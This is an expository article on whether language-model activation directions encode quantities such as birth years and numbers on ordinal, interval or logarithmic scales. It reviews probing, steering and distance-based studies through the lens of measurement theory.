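# Testing whether equal distances along an activation direction encode equal differences in a quantity

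## Ordinal and interval structure in a model's activations

A neural network's activations are long lists of numbers, and some quantities that appear in text, such as years, latitudes and population sizes, are ordered along particular directions in the space of those lists. Equal distances along such a direction may also represent equal differences in the quantity. Measurement theorists call the ordering property ordinal and the stronger, equal-distance property interval.

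In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Meta's language model Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They recorded the model's internal state for each name and looked for directions along which that state varies with the year the model gives. Then they shifted the state for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, along one such direction. As they increased the shift, the model's answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

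Later birth years lie further along the direction, so it preserves their order, but the spacing can still be uneven. The periods from 1900 to 1920 and from 1950 to 1970 both span twenty years, yet the distance along the direction could be several times greater for one than for the other without putting anyone out of order.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one token position, and in Llama 2 13B it has 5,120 entries. Heinzerling and Inui used the activation at the last token of the person's name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

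A *probe* is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts a quantity from activations. For an activation h, it predicts w·h + b, with the weights w and intercept b fitted to examples. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, a regression that first compresses the activations into a few components that vary with the target. Seven components accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years the language model expressed.

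A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space, and an activation's position along the direction is its projection onto that vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the phrase to cognitive scientists who used it in 1976 for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The older usage is closer to the question about birth years, because a number line has spacing as well as order.

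A successful probe shows only that activations carry information about the quantity. This is enough to count as representation under the weakest standard in *Use and usability* (2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. That standard doesn't require an internal state to affect behaviour, so a person's heart rate also represents excitement. To find out whether a model uses a direction, an experimenter has to change activations and observe the output.

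Researchers commonly edit activations in two ways. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation while the model runs, turning h into h + αv, where α is the *dose*. *Activation patching* replaces all or part of an activation with a chosen alternative and lets the model continue from it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a patching experiment in which researchers swapped a small subspace of activations between prompts that mention different years and checked whether the output changed to fit the swapped-in year. Heinzerling and Inui call their edits "directed activation patching", but an edit weight of zero leaves the activation unchanged, so by these definitions they were steering.

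### Scales and the changes they permit

The vocabulary of scales comes from an argument in psychology over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began debating the question in 1932 and had still not agreed by its final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that measurement takes several forms, which can be identified by which changes to the numbers leave the scale equally useful.

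An ordinal scale permits transformation by any increasing function. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that the mineral is harder, so squaring every number loses no information. An interval scale permits only affine maps with positive slope, x′ = ax + b with a > 0, which change the unit and the zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related this way, and so, as Stevens points out, are the dates of different calendars. As a quick test, he says that a scale that still works after someone squares or cubes its values "is not even an interval scale".

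Affine maps preserve ratios of differences, as *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) proves. Replacing every value x with ax + b multiplies each difference by a, because the b cancels, and the a then cancels in the ratio of two differences. Affine maps do not preserve ratios of the values themselves. The Celsius value 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, with a ratio of 1.36. The rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C in either unit, since both are 10 degrees in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit.

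For birth years, the opening question can be expressed as the ratio of the length of the 1950–1970 step to the length of the 1900–1920 step. On an interval scale for years, this ratio is 1, and it stays 1 if we count in decades or start the calendar at a different year. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that preserves order is permitted, and such a relabelling can make the ratio any positive number, so the question has no answer.

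Some scales fall between ordinal and interval. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, describe a hyperordinal scale, whose permitted transformations preserve the order of differences as well as the order of values. Their example maps 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15. Larger gaps stay larger, but the map is not affine. This is possible because no two gaps among the original four numbers are equal, so the map has no equal gaps to keep equal.

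Suppes and Zinnes also explain where a scale type comes from. In their approach, the representational theory of measurement, one starts with objects and observable relations among them and looks for numbers whose relations have the same structure. One then has to work out how far those numbers are unique. "Born before", as a relation among living people, happens to be one of their illustrations. Any numbers that rise with date of birth represent that relation correctly, so the relation alone supports an ordinal scale. An interval scale needs something richer, such as a relation among four objects that holds when the difference between the first two is no greater than the difference between the last two. (Such comparisons must themselves obey certain axioms, which bear on the testing of equal differences.)

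A list of numbers, such as a set of positions along a birth-year direction, therefore has no scale type on its own. Suppes and Zinnes state that someone who knows only the assignment of numbers cannot determine how unique that assignment is. Narens (1981) adds that choosing a scale type for a variable means making empirical assumptions about the variable. Machine learning researchers have mostly left such assumptions unexamined, and Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory.

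### The code and the readout

Let x be the value of the quantity, here a birth year, t the position along the direction, and y the model's output. The *code* is the function f in t = f(x). People born in the same year do not all have the same position, so f(x) gives their average position. The *readout* is the function g in y = g(t), which represents everything the rest of the model does with the position.

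The output y can be the year in the model's answer or a number computed from the model's probabilities. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a computed number with the smaller Llama-2-7B. The prompt gives a name followed by "was born in 19", and y is the average of the ten possible next digits, each weighted by its probability. This expected decade can vary continuously from 0 to 9, whereas the decade in a written answer can change only in whole steps.

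Ordinal structure means that f is increasing. Interval structure in x means that f is affine, so t = f(x) = ax + b with a > 0. For whole years, if equal differences in x always have equal lengths along the direction, then every one-year step has the same length a, and adding up the steps from 1900 gives f(x) = f(1900) + a(x − 1900), which is affine.

Codes for birth year can differ widely and still meet the weaker, ordinal condition. Three example codes all increase from 1900 on, so each would have a perfect rank correlation with birth year.

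| Code | 1900 | 1920 | 1950 | 1970 | 1950–1970 step divided by 1900–1920 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = (x − 1900)/10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| t = log 119 − log(2019 − x) | 0 | 0.184 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 1.86 |
| t = ((x − 1900)/10)² | 0 | 4 | 25 | 49 | 6 |

Only the first has interval structure in years, but all three satisfy Heinzerling and Inui's definition of a monotonic representation. The definition requires the activations for different values to differ by positive multiples of a single vector. The multiple must be larger for a larger value, but it can be larger by any amount. They use "linear representation" to mean that the activations differ along one line, whether or not f, the function that places years on that line, is itself straight.

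### Naming the variable

If the position t along a direction equals log x, then equal distances along it represent equal differences in log x, which are equal ratios in x. The direction therefore has interval structure for log x but only ordinal structure for x. Saying that a direction has interval structure is incomplete without naming the variable.

This matters in practice because models may encode quantities logarithmically. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites earlier work that found logarithmic spacing in the activations of language models. Under Weber's law of human perception, the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size. A logarithmic code with the same precision everywhere would produce that pattern.

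The second row of the table comes from *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents the tokens for 1900 to 1999. The activations form a curve. Positions along it follow calendar order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances along it are not proportional to differences in years. The distances closely track differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released the model. By this formula, the step from 1950 to 1970 is about 1.86 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1920. Because the study used year tokens rather than people's birth years, and measured distances along a curve rather than a straight direction, it does not answer the opening question for Llama 2. It does show that the same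 activations can be ordered but unevenly spaced in years and evenly spaced in another variable.

The best description of the variable may change from layer to layer. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports probes on ten models that compared two measures of distance between years, one based on the logarithm of the number and one centred on a reference year. The logarithmic measure dominated in early layers and the reference-year measure emerged in later ones, though how strongly depended on the model. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, replacing the activations for years with activations from four-digit numbers that had no temporal meaning gave the predicted result more than 90% of the time in early layers. In those layers, "number that looks like a year" may describe the variable better than "year".

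Even "birth year" is ambiguous. Heinzerling and Inui fitted their regression to the year the model expresses, while the probes in *Pretty Linear Liars* target the person's true birth year. These values of x differ for people whose birth year the model gets wrong.

### Does relabelling make spacing arbitrary?

A sceptic may object that the spacing of positions along a direction is arbitrary, because replacing each position t with t³ preserves their order. Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020) argue in *A New Degree of Freedom for Opinion Dynamics Models* that if S is a valid ordinal scale for an opinion in a survey, then its square (for positive scores) and its exponential are equally valid. The sceptic could likewise ask why one labelling of a birth-year direction should be better than another.

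Positions in activation space are coordinates of points in a vector space, and the network operates on those points largely by adding vectors and multiplying them by matrices, so the positions cannot be relabeled arbitrarily. Some changes of coordinates, however, only redescribe the same model. At the last step of a language model, for instance, the score of each candidate token depends on the inner product of a context vector and a token vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix and applying the compensating matrix to the context vectors gives the same output probabilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) shows that, for a broad family of models and under suitable conditions, the probabilities a model assigns determine its representations up to a linear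 transformation. A claim about the model, rather than about one choice of basis, should hold under changes like these.

Spacing along a straight line does survive them. Suppose the activations for different birth years lie on the line h = p + tu, where p is a point and u a vector. Apply any invertible affine change of coordinates, h′ = Ah + c. Then

h′ = (Ap + c) + t(Au).

The points still lie on a line, now with direction Au, and each point keeps its coefficient t. The change multiplies every distance along the line by the length of Au divided by the length of u, so the ratios between distances stay the same. If the 1950–1970 step is 1.86 times the 1900–1920 step in one basis, it is 1.86 times that step in every basis. No affine map of the space turns t into t³ along a line, so the cubing function is not one of these changes.

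Many other measurements depend on the choice of basis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the largest group of transformations that preserves them. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve angles and cosine similarities. Lengths, distances and the size of an intervention also require a fixed scale. An intervention of size 5 therefore has no meaning independent of the basis, but doubling an intervention along the same direction does. Inside an attention head, which compares query vectors with key vectors, any invertible matrix applied to one side can be offset on the other. Such a matrix can change angles, so even angles there are not properties of the function the model computes, but it preserves ratios along a single line.

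Probe weights and steering vectors also respond differently to a change of basis, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If both are (1, 1) and the second coordinate is stretched tenfold, the steering vector becomes (1, 10), but the weights must become (1, 0.1) for the probe to give the same reading. The two lists now point in quite different directions. Yao and colleagues conclude that using probe weights as a steering vector requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

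The argument for ratios also requires the activations to lie on one straight line. Modell and colleagues explain why a network might place them on a curve instead. If the curve has x along one axis and x² along another, later layers can extract either function with a linear operation. If x is the number of decades since 1900, projecting the curve onto the first axis gives the first row of the table, with a step ratio of 1, and projecting it onto the second gives the third row, with a ratio of 6. Both directions put the years in perfect order, but the spacing depends on which direction is chosen. Measuring along the curve instead requires choosing a metric.

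### What makes the spacing matter

A distance can survive a change of basis and still be uninformative. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), which searches for distances that survive every relabelling a model allows, includes a deliberately useless one that equals 1 between any two different points. This distance survives every relabelling but carries almost no information. Spacing along a birth-year direction could likewise survive a change of basis yet make no difference to anything the model does with the points.

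Ordinary prompting cannot show whether equal distances along an activation direction encode equal differences in a quantity. Suppose a model encodes a quantity x as f(x), and its readout g turns that code into the output g(f(x)). If we replace the code with φ(f(x)), where φ is any strictly increasing function, and have the readout undo φ before applying g, the output is still g(f(x)) for every x. A model with a logarithmic code and an exponential readout can therefore answer every question about birth years exactly as a model with a linear code and a linear readout would.

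A good fit from a linear probe also does not establish that equal distances along its direction encode equal differences in the quantity. Suppes and Zinnes discuss instruments with a pointer, such as a kitchen scale. Its maker marks the pointer's position for two known weights and divides the space between them evenly. The even divisions are legitimate because, by Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A linear probe marks even divisions along a direction in much the same way, but no established law guarantees that the model treats them as even. The probe may also have found a direction the model does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* uses birth years as its test case because a usable direction exists there, so when a probe fails to steer the model, the probe is at fault.

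An operation could make spacing matter if its result depends on the spacing. Carpentras and colleagues give a simple example with averaging. Two people hold opposite opinions, which one scale records as 0.3 and 0.9, a second as 0.4 and 0.6, and a third as 0.2 and 0.6. All three scales put the neutral point at 0.5 and agree on who stands on which side, so comparing the two opinions gives the same result on every scale. But if the two people meet halfway, they end up at 0.6 on the first scale, 0.5 on the second and 0.4 on the third, which is on one side, neutral, or on the other side.

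Steering is an operation of this kind because it adds a fixed amount to t. The output becomes g(f(x) + α), and φ no longer cancels. For example, two models might have readouts that exactly undo their codes, one with the straight code from the first row of the table and the other with the logarithmic code from the second. Suppose α is chosen separately for each model so that the output for someone born in 1900 becomes 1920. For someone born in 1950, adding the same α gives 1970 in the first model and between 1961 and 1962 in the second.

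A real model's readout, g, may not exactly invert its code, f. Along the direction that moved Popper's birth year most regularly, Heinzerling and Inui's doses of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gave 1902, 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, in steps of 27, 28, 11 and 44 years. All five runs start from the same position, f(1902), so the irregular steps describe g. They can show whether the code for birth years is uneven only if further evidence links f to g.

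## What probes and spacing measurements show before any intervention

The effect of steering depends on both how a model encodes a quantity and how it reads that encoding, so steering alone cannot separate the two. To study the encoding by itself, a researcher can record the model's activations for many known values of the quantity, without intervening, and measure how they are spaced. The answer often depends on the method. For numbers, researchers have reported both "linear" and "logarithmic" results for the same models.

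Most studies begin with a linear probe and report R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe's predictions account for, preferably on held-out examples. Many researchers then train a small neural network, called an MLP, on the same activations and conclude that the quantity is represented linearly if the MLP predicts no better. Some also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values.

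Another method, which needs no probe, is to compute the distance between the activations for every pair of values x and y and find which formula best predicts those distances. The distances should be proportional to |x − y| if the spacing is linear and to |log x − log y| if it is logarithmic. A power law, |xᵖ − yᵖ| with a fitted exponent p, covers spacings between the two.

### How well a straight line fits a logarithm

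Suppose that a model's code is exactly t = log x, with no noise, and that the values of x are spread evenly over a range. The best straight line in x then explains this share of the variance in t:

R² = Cov(x, log x)² / (Var(x) · Var(log x))

For x from 1 to 1000, the covariance of x and its natural logarithm is 246.8 and their variances are 83,167 and 0.952, which gives an R² of 0.77. The base of the logarithm does not affect R². The slope of log x is 1/x, so values at the bottom of this range are spaced 1000 times as widely on the log scale as values at the top.

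| Range of x | R² of a straight line | Spacing at the bottom divided by spacing at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.77 | 1000 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.93 | 10 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 0.99996 | 1.05 |

An R² of 0.93 would count as a strong linear result in most probing studies, but here it comes from a code whose spacing varies tenfold. Over a narrow range, the share of variance left unexplained is about ε²/15, where ε is half the width of the range divided by its midpoint. For 1900 to 2000, ε is 50/1950, so the unexplained share is about 0.00004, which no realistic experiment could detect. Missing it does little harm, because over this range "evenly spaced in years" and "evenly spaced in the logarithm of the year" are nearly the same claim.

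AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Number Representations in LLMs* that narrow ranges may explain why researchers so often report linear codes, citing Heinzerling and Inui's work as an example. The point is much stronger for populations, which run from thousands to billions, than for birth years, where the logarithm of the year is close to a straight line even over several centuries.

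A good straight-line fit can also hide other kinds of uneven spacing between birth years. If the years are spread evenly over the century, a straight line explains 94% of the variance in the squared code, t = ((x − 1900)/10)², even though its step ratio is 6. It explains 95% of the variance in the code based on log(2019 − x).

Activations are noisy, so an R² below 1 could reflect noise, uneven spacing or both. The pattern of the errors helps to separate them. Noise scatters positions on both sides of the line at every value, while a curved code puts the average position above the line in some parts of the range and below it in others. A plot of average position against x is therefore better evidence about spacing than R², unless the direction was chosen to make the plot straight.

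### The scale that comes from the probe

A linear probe is usually fitted to make the plot of position against label straight. The fitting procedure searches a space of thousands of dimensions for the direction along which positions best match the labels, so the kind of even spacing it favors depends on whether the labels are years or logarithms. With enough free parameters, separate fits to the same activations can produce even spacing on both scales.

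A probe can fit well simply because it has too few values to fit. Each value of the quantity gives the probe one equation, w·h + b = label, and the probe has one adjustable weight per dimension plus the intercept. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports an R² of 1.0 at every layer for a probe fitted to 26 numbers in activations with 4,096 dimensions. Unless the 26 activations are affinely dependent, a probe can fit any labels to them exactly, including x, log x and random numbers.

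Testing on held-out examples reveals this only if their values are also absent from the training set. Suppose a data set contains fifty people born in 1950, and forty of them are in the training set. The probe can learn where 1950 belongs and place the other ten correctly, even if the model's encoding of birth years is far from evenly spaced.

When activations lie on a curve, a linear probe can also fit more than one scale, even with plenty of data. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, log x and (log x)², for values of x spread evenly from 10 to 100. A probe can recover log x exactly from the first coordinate, or recover x with an R² above 0.99 by combining both. We therefore can't determine from these fits whether the model treats equal steps in x or equal steps in log x as even.

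Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this can happen with years. They observe that how often two year words appear near each other in text depends mainly on how many years separate them. They derive from this that the vectors for years should follow a curved path on which each principal component (an axis of greatest remaining variance) rises and falls as a sine or cosine of the year. The vectors of word-embedding models and of a language model match the prediction. A linear probe can add several of these waves together to approximate a straight line. In their experiment, every extra component improved the probe's estimate of the year. Once there were as many components as training years, the error on the training years vanished, while the error on other years spiked.

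A linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through a fixed nonlinear map and then through a small network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. The activations lay on a saddle-shaped surface, and the probe did not use the directions in which the surface bent.

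An ordinary probe gave an R² of essentially 1 on three networks of width 1,024, of which one was trained with a penalty on large weights, one was trained without it, and one was random. A reverse test instead predicts the activations from the variables and measures how much of the variance in the activations the variables explain. On this test, the network trained with the penalty scored 0.99, the one trained without it scored 0.78, and the random one scored about 0.2. A high reverse score would be good evidence that the activations lie close to a straight line or flat plane on which the variable is evenly spaced. A low score is harder to interpret, because a variable also scores low if the network encodes it faithfully along a curve or if it shares the activations with many other features.

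Curvature can also contribute to a probe's errors. *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation* (Lutterbach and Hoy, 2026) traced part of the error of linear probes on galaxy images to places where the surface of activations bends differently from the quantity. Correcting for the mismatch raised R² within small neighbourhoods by 0.006 to 0.010, a small effect in that setting.

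Sometimes the order, as well as the scale, comes from the probe rather than the activations. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in ordinary web text by their order of magnitude and fitted probes in three language models. The probes reached an R² above 0.93 on training data but between 0.54 and 0.69 on test data. The average activations for each order of magnitude showed no clear progression from small to large along the main axes on which they differed. These averages spread across four or five dimensions, whereas those for columns in a table lay mostly along one.

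### Space and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained the best-known linear probes for continuous quantities. They ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Three data sets contained places, labelled by latitude and longitude. The others contained historical figures, labelled by year of death; songs, films and books, labelled by release date; and New York Times headlines, labelled by publication date. For each layer they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) and tested it on names left out of the fitting.

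These are the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, at 60% of its depth:

| Data set | Linear probe, R² | MLP probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

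Gurnee and Tegmark took the small gaps between the columns as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" in a linearly decodable way. The difference matters for spacing. Comparing the linear probe with an MLP can reveal an uneven code if the quantity lies along only one direction. The linear probe's R² for x could then be no higher than that of a straight-line fit to the code, which is 0.77 for log x between 1 and 1000, and an MLP could do better by undoing the logarithm. But if the activations follow a curve through many dimensions, the linear probe can recover x by combining those dimensions, so an MLP would add little. The R² of 0.835 for historical figures is also lower than the 0.94 that the squared code would give without noise.

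Two of Gurnee and Tegmark's further checks bear more directly on spacing. In the first, they removed a whole country, century or decade from the probe's training data and looked at where the probe placed it. They scored each prediction by the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than it was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out a century barely raised the error for historical figures, from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out a country more than doubled it for places in the world, from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the probes were probably both finding features the model had learned and "memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates", which would mean that the probes supplied the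 scale.

In the second check, the researchers limited the probe to the few principal components with the most variance. As they allowed more components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R², so the order of places and dates could be read from a handful of dimensions, while the literal coordinates needed many more. This pattern would be expected if the model's layout preserved order but used different spacing from degrees and years. However, the researchers also noticed that the first few components mainly separated types of name, such as cities from landmarks.

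### A linear result about logarithms

Numbers cover a far wider range than years, so the difference between linear and logarithmic spacing should be obvious. Later papers most often cite *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) in support of linear spacing. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, using a thousand problems for each length. They fitted ridge regressions to the activations at the last digit of each number. The correlations were very high at every layer, and MLP probes had no clear advantage.

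Zhu and colleagues used the base-2 logarithm of each number as the probe's label in all their experiments, because a regression on values that range from ten to billions is numerically unstable. Equal distances along their probe's direction therefore correspond, as well as the fit allows, to equal *ratios* between numbers. "Linearly" in the title describes the mapping from activations to log₂ x.

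Later descriptions of the result vary:

- Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, report it correctly, as evidence that models encode integers linearly "in log-space".
- AlQuabeh and colleagues cite it for the common assumption that models space numbers uniformly, though they also discuss its signs of nonlinearity.
- *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* states that linear targets predicted probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones. Zhu and colleagues made no such comparison.

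The supposed contradiction that the last of these papers set out to resolve, between this linear result and the logarithmic ones, is therefore largely a misreading. Zhu and colleagues never fitted probes to x itself, so their good fit to log₂ x is no evidence that the models' spacing is logarithmic rather than linear.

The high R² is also easier to reach than it looks. With equal numbers of examples at each length from two to ten digits, and values spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone explains about 99% of the variance in log x, so a probe that only counted digits could score 0.99. Zhu and colleagues found that first-layer predictions did cluster by length. To test whether the probes captured more than length, they also fitted probes to random numbers with the same number of digits as the real ones, and these did worse. On a stricter measure, the probes' predictions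 fell within 1% of the true number less than half the time at every layer.

Yuchi and colleagues got more precise results with probes that also predicted log₂ x, for numbers written either in full or in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². On prompts built from a fixed template, a probe on Mistral-7B's activations reached an R² above 0.998, with a typical error of 2.3%. Digit counts alone would give an R² of about 0.988 for their two-digit to nine-digit numbers, so this probe recovered more than the length of each number.

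The probe direction was not stable, though. A probe fitted to numbers in one notation predicted numbers in the other with an R² of only 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation it was fitted to. A probe both fitted to and tested on numbers from real scientific papers reached 0.51. The researchers think numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces. If so, anyone measuring spacing along "the number direction" would first have to specify the notation and the kind of text.

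### Projections with and without labels

One way to keep the labels from shaping the direction is to choose it without them. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared two methods on the same six models. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS), which Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, requires labels, which here are the numbers themselves.

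They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten and placed each number in a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=". They recorded the activation at the final equals sign, projected it onto the chosen direction, and averaged the positions in each group. Their scaling index β is the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows with each power of ten. If positions are proportional to x, each gap is ten times the one before, so β is 10. If positions are proportional to log x, all gaps are equal and β is 1. If β is between 1 and 10, positions follow a power of x with exponent log₁₀ β. A β below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithm.

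| Model | β from PCA | β from PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The two methods disagree for every model, with PCA always showing more compression than PLS. For Llama-2-7B, the PCA positions are compressed slightly more than a logarithm, while the PLS positions grow roughly as x to the power 0.42. For Mistral-7B, the PCA positions are nearly perfectly logarithmic, while the PLS positions grow faster than x, though the PLS estimate has a standard deviation of 8.28. Rank correlations were high under both methods for most models, so checking order alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

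AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement between PCA and PLS to the labels. PLS maximises covariance with the numbers, and the largest group has by far the most influence on that covariance, so PLS favours directions that separate the largest numbers from the rest. Part of the disagreement may also come from comparing different layers, because the researchers reported each method at the layer where it worked best. For Llama-2-7B, this was layer 3 for PCA and layer 5 for PLS.

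PCA avoids the labels but has its own bias, because the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that encodes magnitude. Each group of numbers in these data also has its own length, so the researchers ran a control with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, the letters showed much less order than the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the letters gave a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.94 for numbers. The PCA direction explained less of the variance for letters (16%) than for numbers (31%), but the compressed spacing in this model could still be largely an effect of length.

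The same paper also applied one-component PLS to birth years in Llama-3.1-8B and found a rank correlation of 0.84 and a β of 0.50, which the researchers interpreted as strong compression. They had divided the people into four equally sized groups between the earliest and latest years, which could mean equal spans of years or equal numbers of people. If the groups covered equal spans, even spacing would give a β of 1. If they held equal numbers of people, and famous people cluster in recent decades, later groups would cover shorter spans, and β could be below 1 even if the spacing were perfectly even.

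### Distances between activations

Comparing distances between pairs of activations does not require choosing a direction. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* does this most systematically, covering 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The paper averages the activations for each quantity over five sentences. Its main tests compare the distances between all pairs with the linear, logarithmic and power-law formulas, in 16 layers each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

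Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in every layer, for all three quantities and both models, whether the distance was Euclidean or based on angles. For numbers in the best layers of Llama, the logarithmic formula explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14–32% for the linear formula. A power law fitted to the numbers had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes it almost identical in shape to a logarithm. The result was less clear for durations, where the power law beat the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's by a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

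Distances between activations can fit |x − y| poorly even when the spacing is even. Under the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the distance between two year words depends only on the number of years between them, so every ten-year step has the same length. But the path through the years bends, so the straight-line distance levels off as the gap grows. If the tendency of two years to appear together falls exponentially with the gap Δ, the squared distance is proportional to 1 − exp(−Δ/σ), where σ sets how quickly that tendency falls. A linear formula would fit those distances badly. Modell and colleagues argue that the similarity between activations may reflect the shortest path along such a curve, which is a reason to compare near neighbours, or measure along the curve, before comparing distant points.

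Bending cannot explain the result for numbers. If distance depended only on the gap between two numbers and grew with it, however unevenly, ranking the pairs by distance would give the same order as ranking them by gap, and the rank correlation with the linear formula would be 1. In Llama's best layers, that correlation was between 0.51 and 0.69, while the correlation with the logarithmic formula was between 0.93 and 0.96. The pair 10 and 20 must therefore often lie further apart than pairs of larger numbers with a bigger gap.

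This comparison ranks distances, so it tests only for a hyperordinal scale, on which the order of differences is meaningful. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* notes that other smooth ways of compressing large values would produce similar rank correlations, so the evidence supports compression in general more firmly than logarithmic compression in particular.

Wording could also explain the distances. For numbers, the digit count explained 8–15% of the variance in a joint analysis, while the logarithm explained 55–63%. The problem is more serious for durations and lengths, because the prompts used mixed units. Equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than different amounts in the same unit. Since larger amounts tend to come with larger units, part of the apparent logarithmic spacing for durations and lengths may be spacing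 between the words for the units. The study's plan included a repeat in a single unit if this happened, but it was not carried out.

The study also looked at neighbouring values, where bending matters least. It defined precision as one divided by the distance between neighbours and predicted that precision would fall as values grow. Llama's numbers met the prediction in 31 of 33 layers, but Mistral's did not. The prediction itself is questionable, because a logarithmic code places numbers one apart closer together as they grow, so precision should rise. A more informative exploratory analysis adjusted for the size of each step in log x. The adjusted measure stayed nearly flat, as logarithmic spacing implies.

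Measuring this spacing does not show how much the model uses it. In the same study, edits at the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing had almost no effect on the model's comparisons.

### Years measured from the present

The plain logarithm is close to linear over calendar years, so an uneven code for them more plausibly measures distance from some reference year. In *The Other Mind*, 12 models rated the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. The paper compares these ratings with three measures of distance: the difference between the years' logarithms, the number of character edits needed to turn one year into the other, and a logarithmic distance centred on 2025. The centred measure replaces each year x with log |2025 − x|, then subtracts the two logarithms if both years fall on the same side of 2025 and adds them if they don't.

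The measure centred on 2025 fitted best for 6 of the 12 models, with an R² of 0.58 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-14B. Plain logarithms or character edits fitted better for four others, and no measure predicted the ratings from the two smallest Llama models. The researchers chose 2025 rather than estimating it from the data. When they looked for the years that each model distinguished most sharply, they found a clear centre in only five models, with centres ranging from 2010 to 2024. As a control, they also asked the models to rate the similarity of plain numbers. For GPT-4o, the measure centred on 2025 fitted these ratings slightly better than the plain logarithm did (0.65 against 0.63), which suggests that the measure reflects something besides a sense of the present.

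In the ten open models, the researchers selected neurons that respond more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". They then fitted the neurons' activity to log |2025 − x|, separately for past and future years. The best fit, in a late layer of Qwen2.5-72B, had an R² of 0.756 for past years. Activity was lowest near the reference year and rose on both sides of it. Such a signal cannot order years across the whole range without another signal that separates past from future, because 2015 and 2035 are equally far from 2025 and would produce the same activity.

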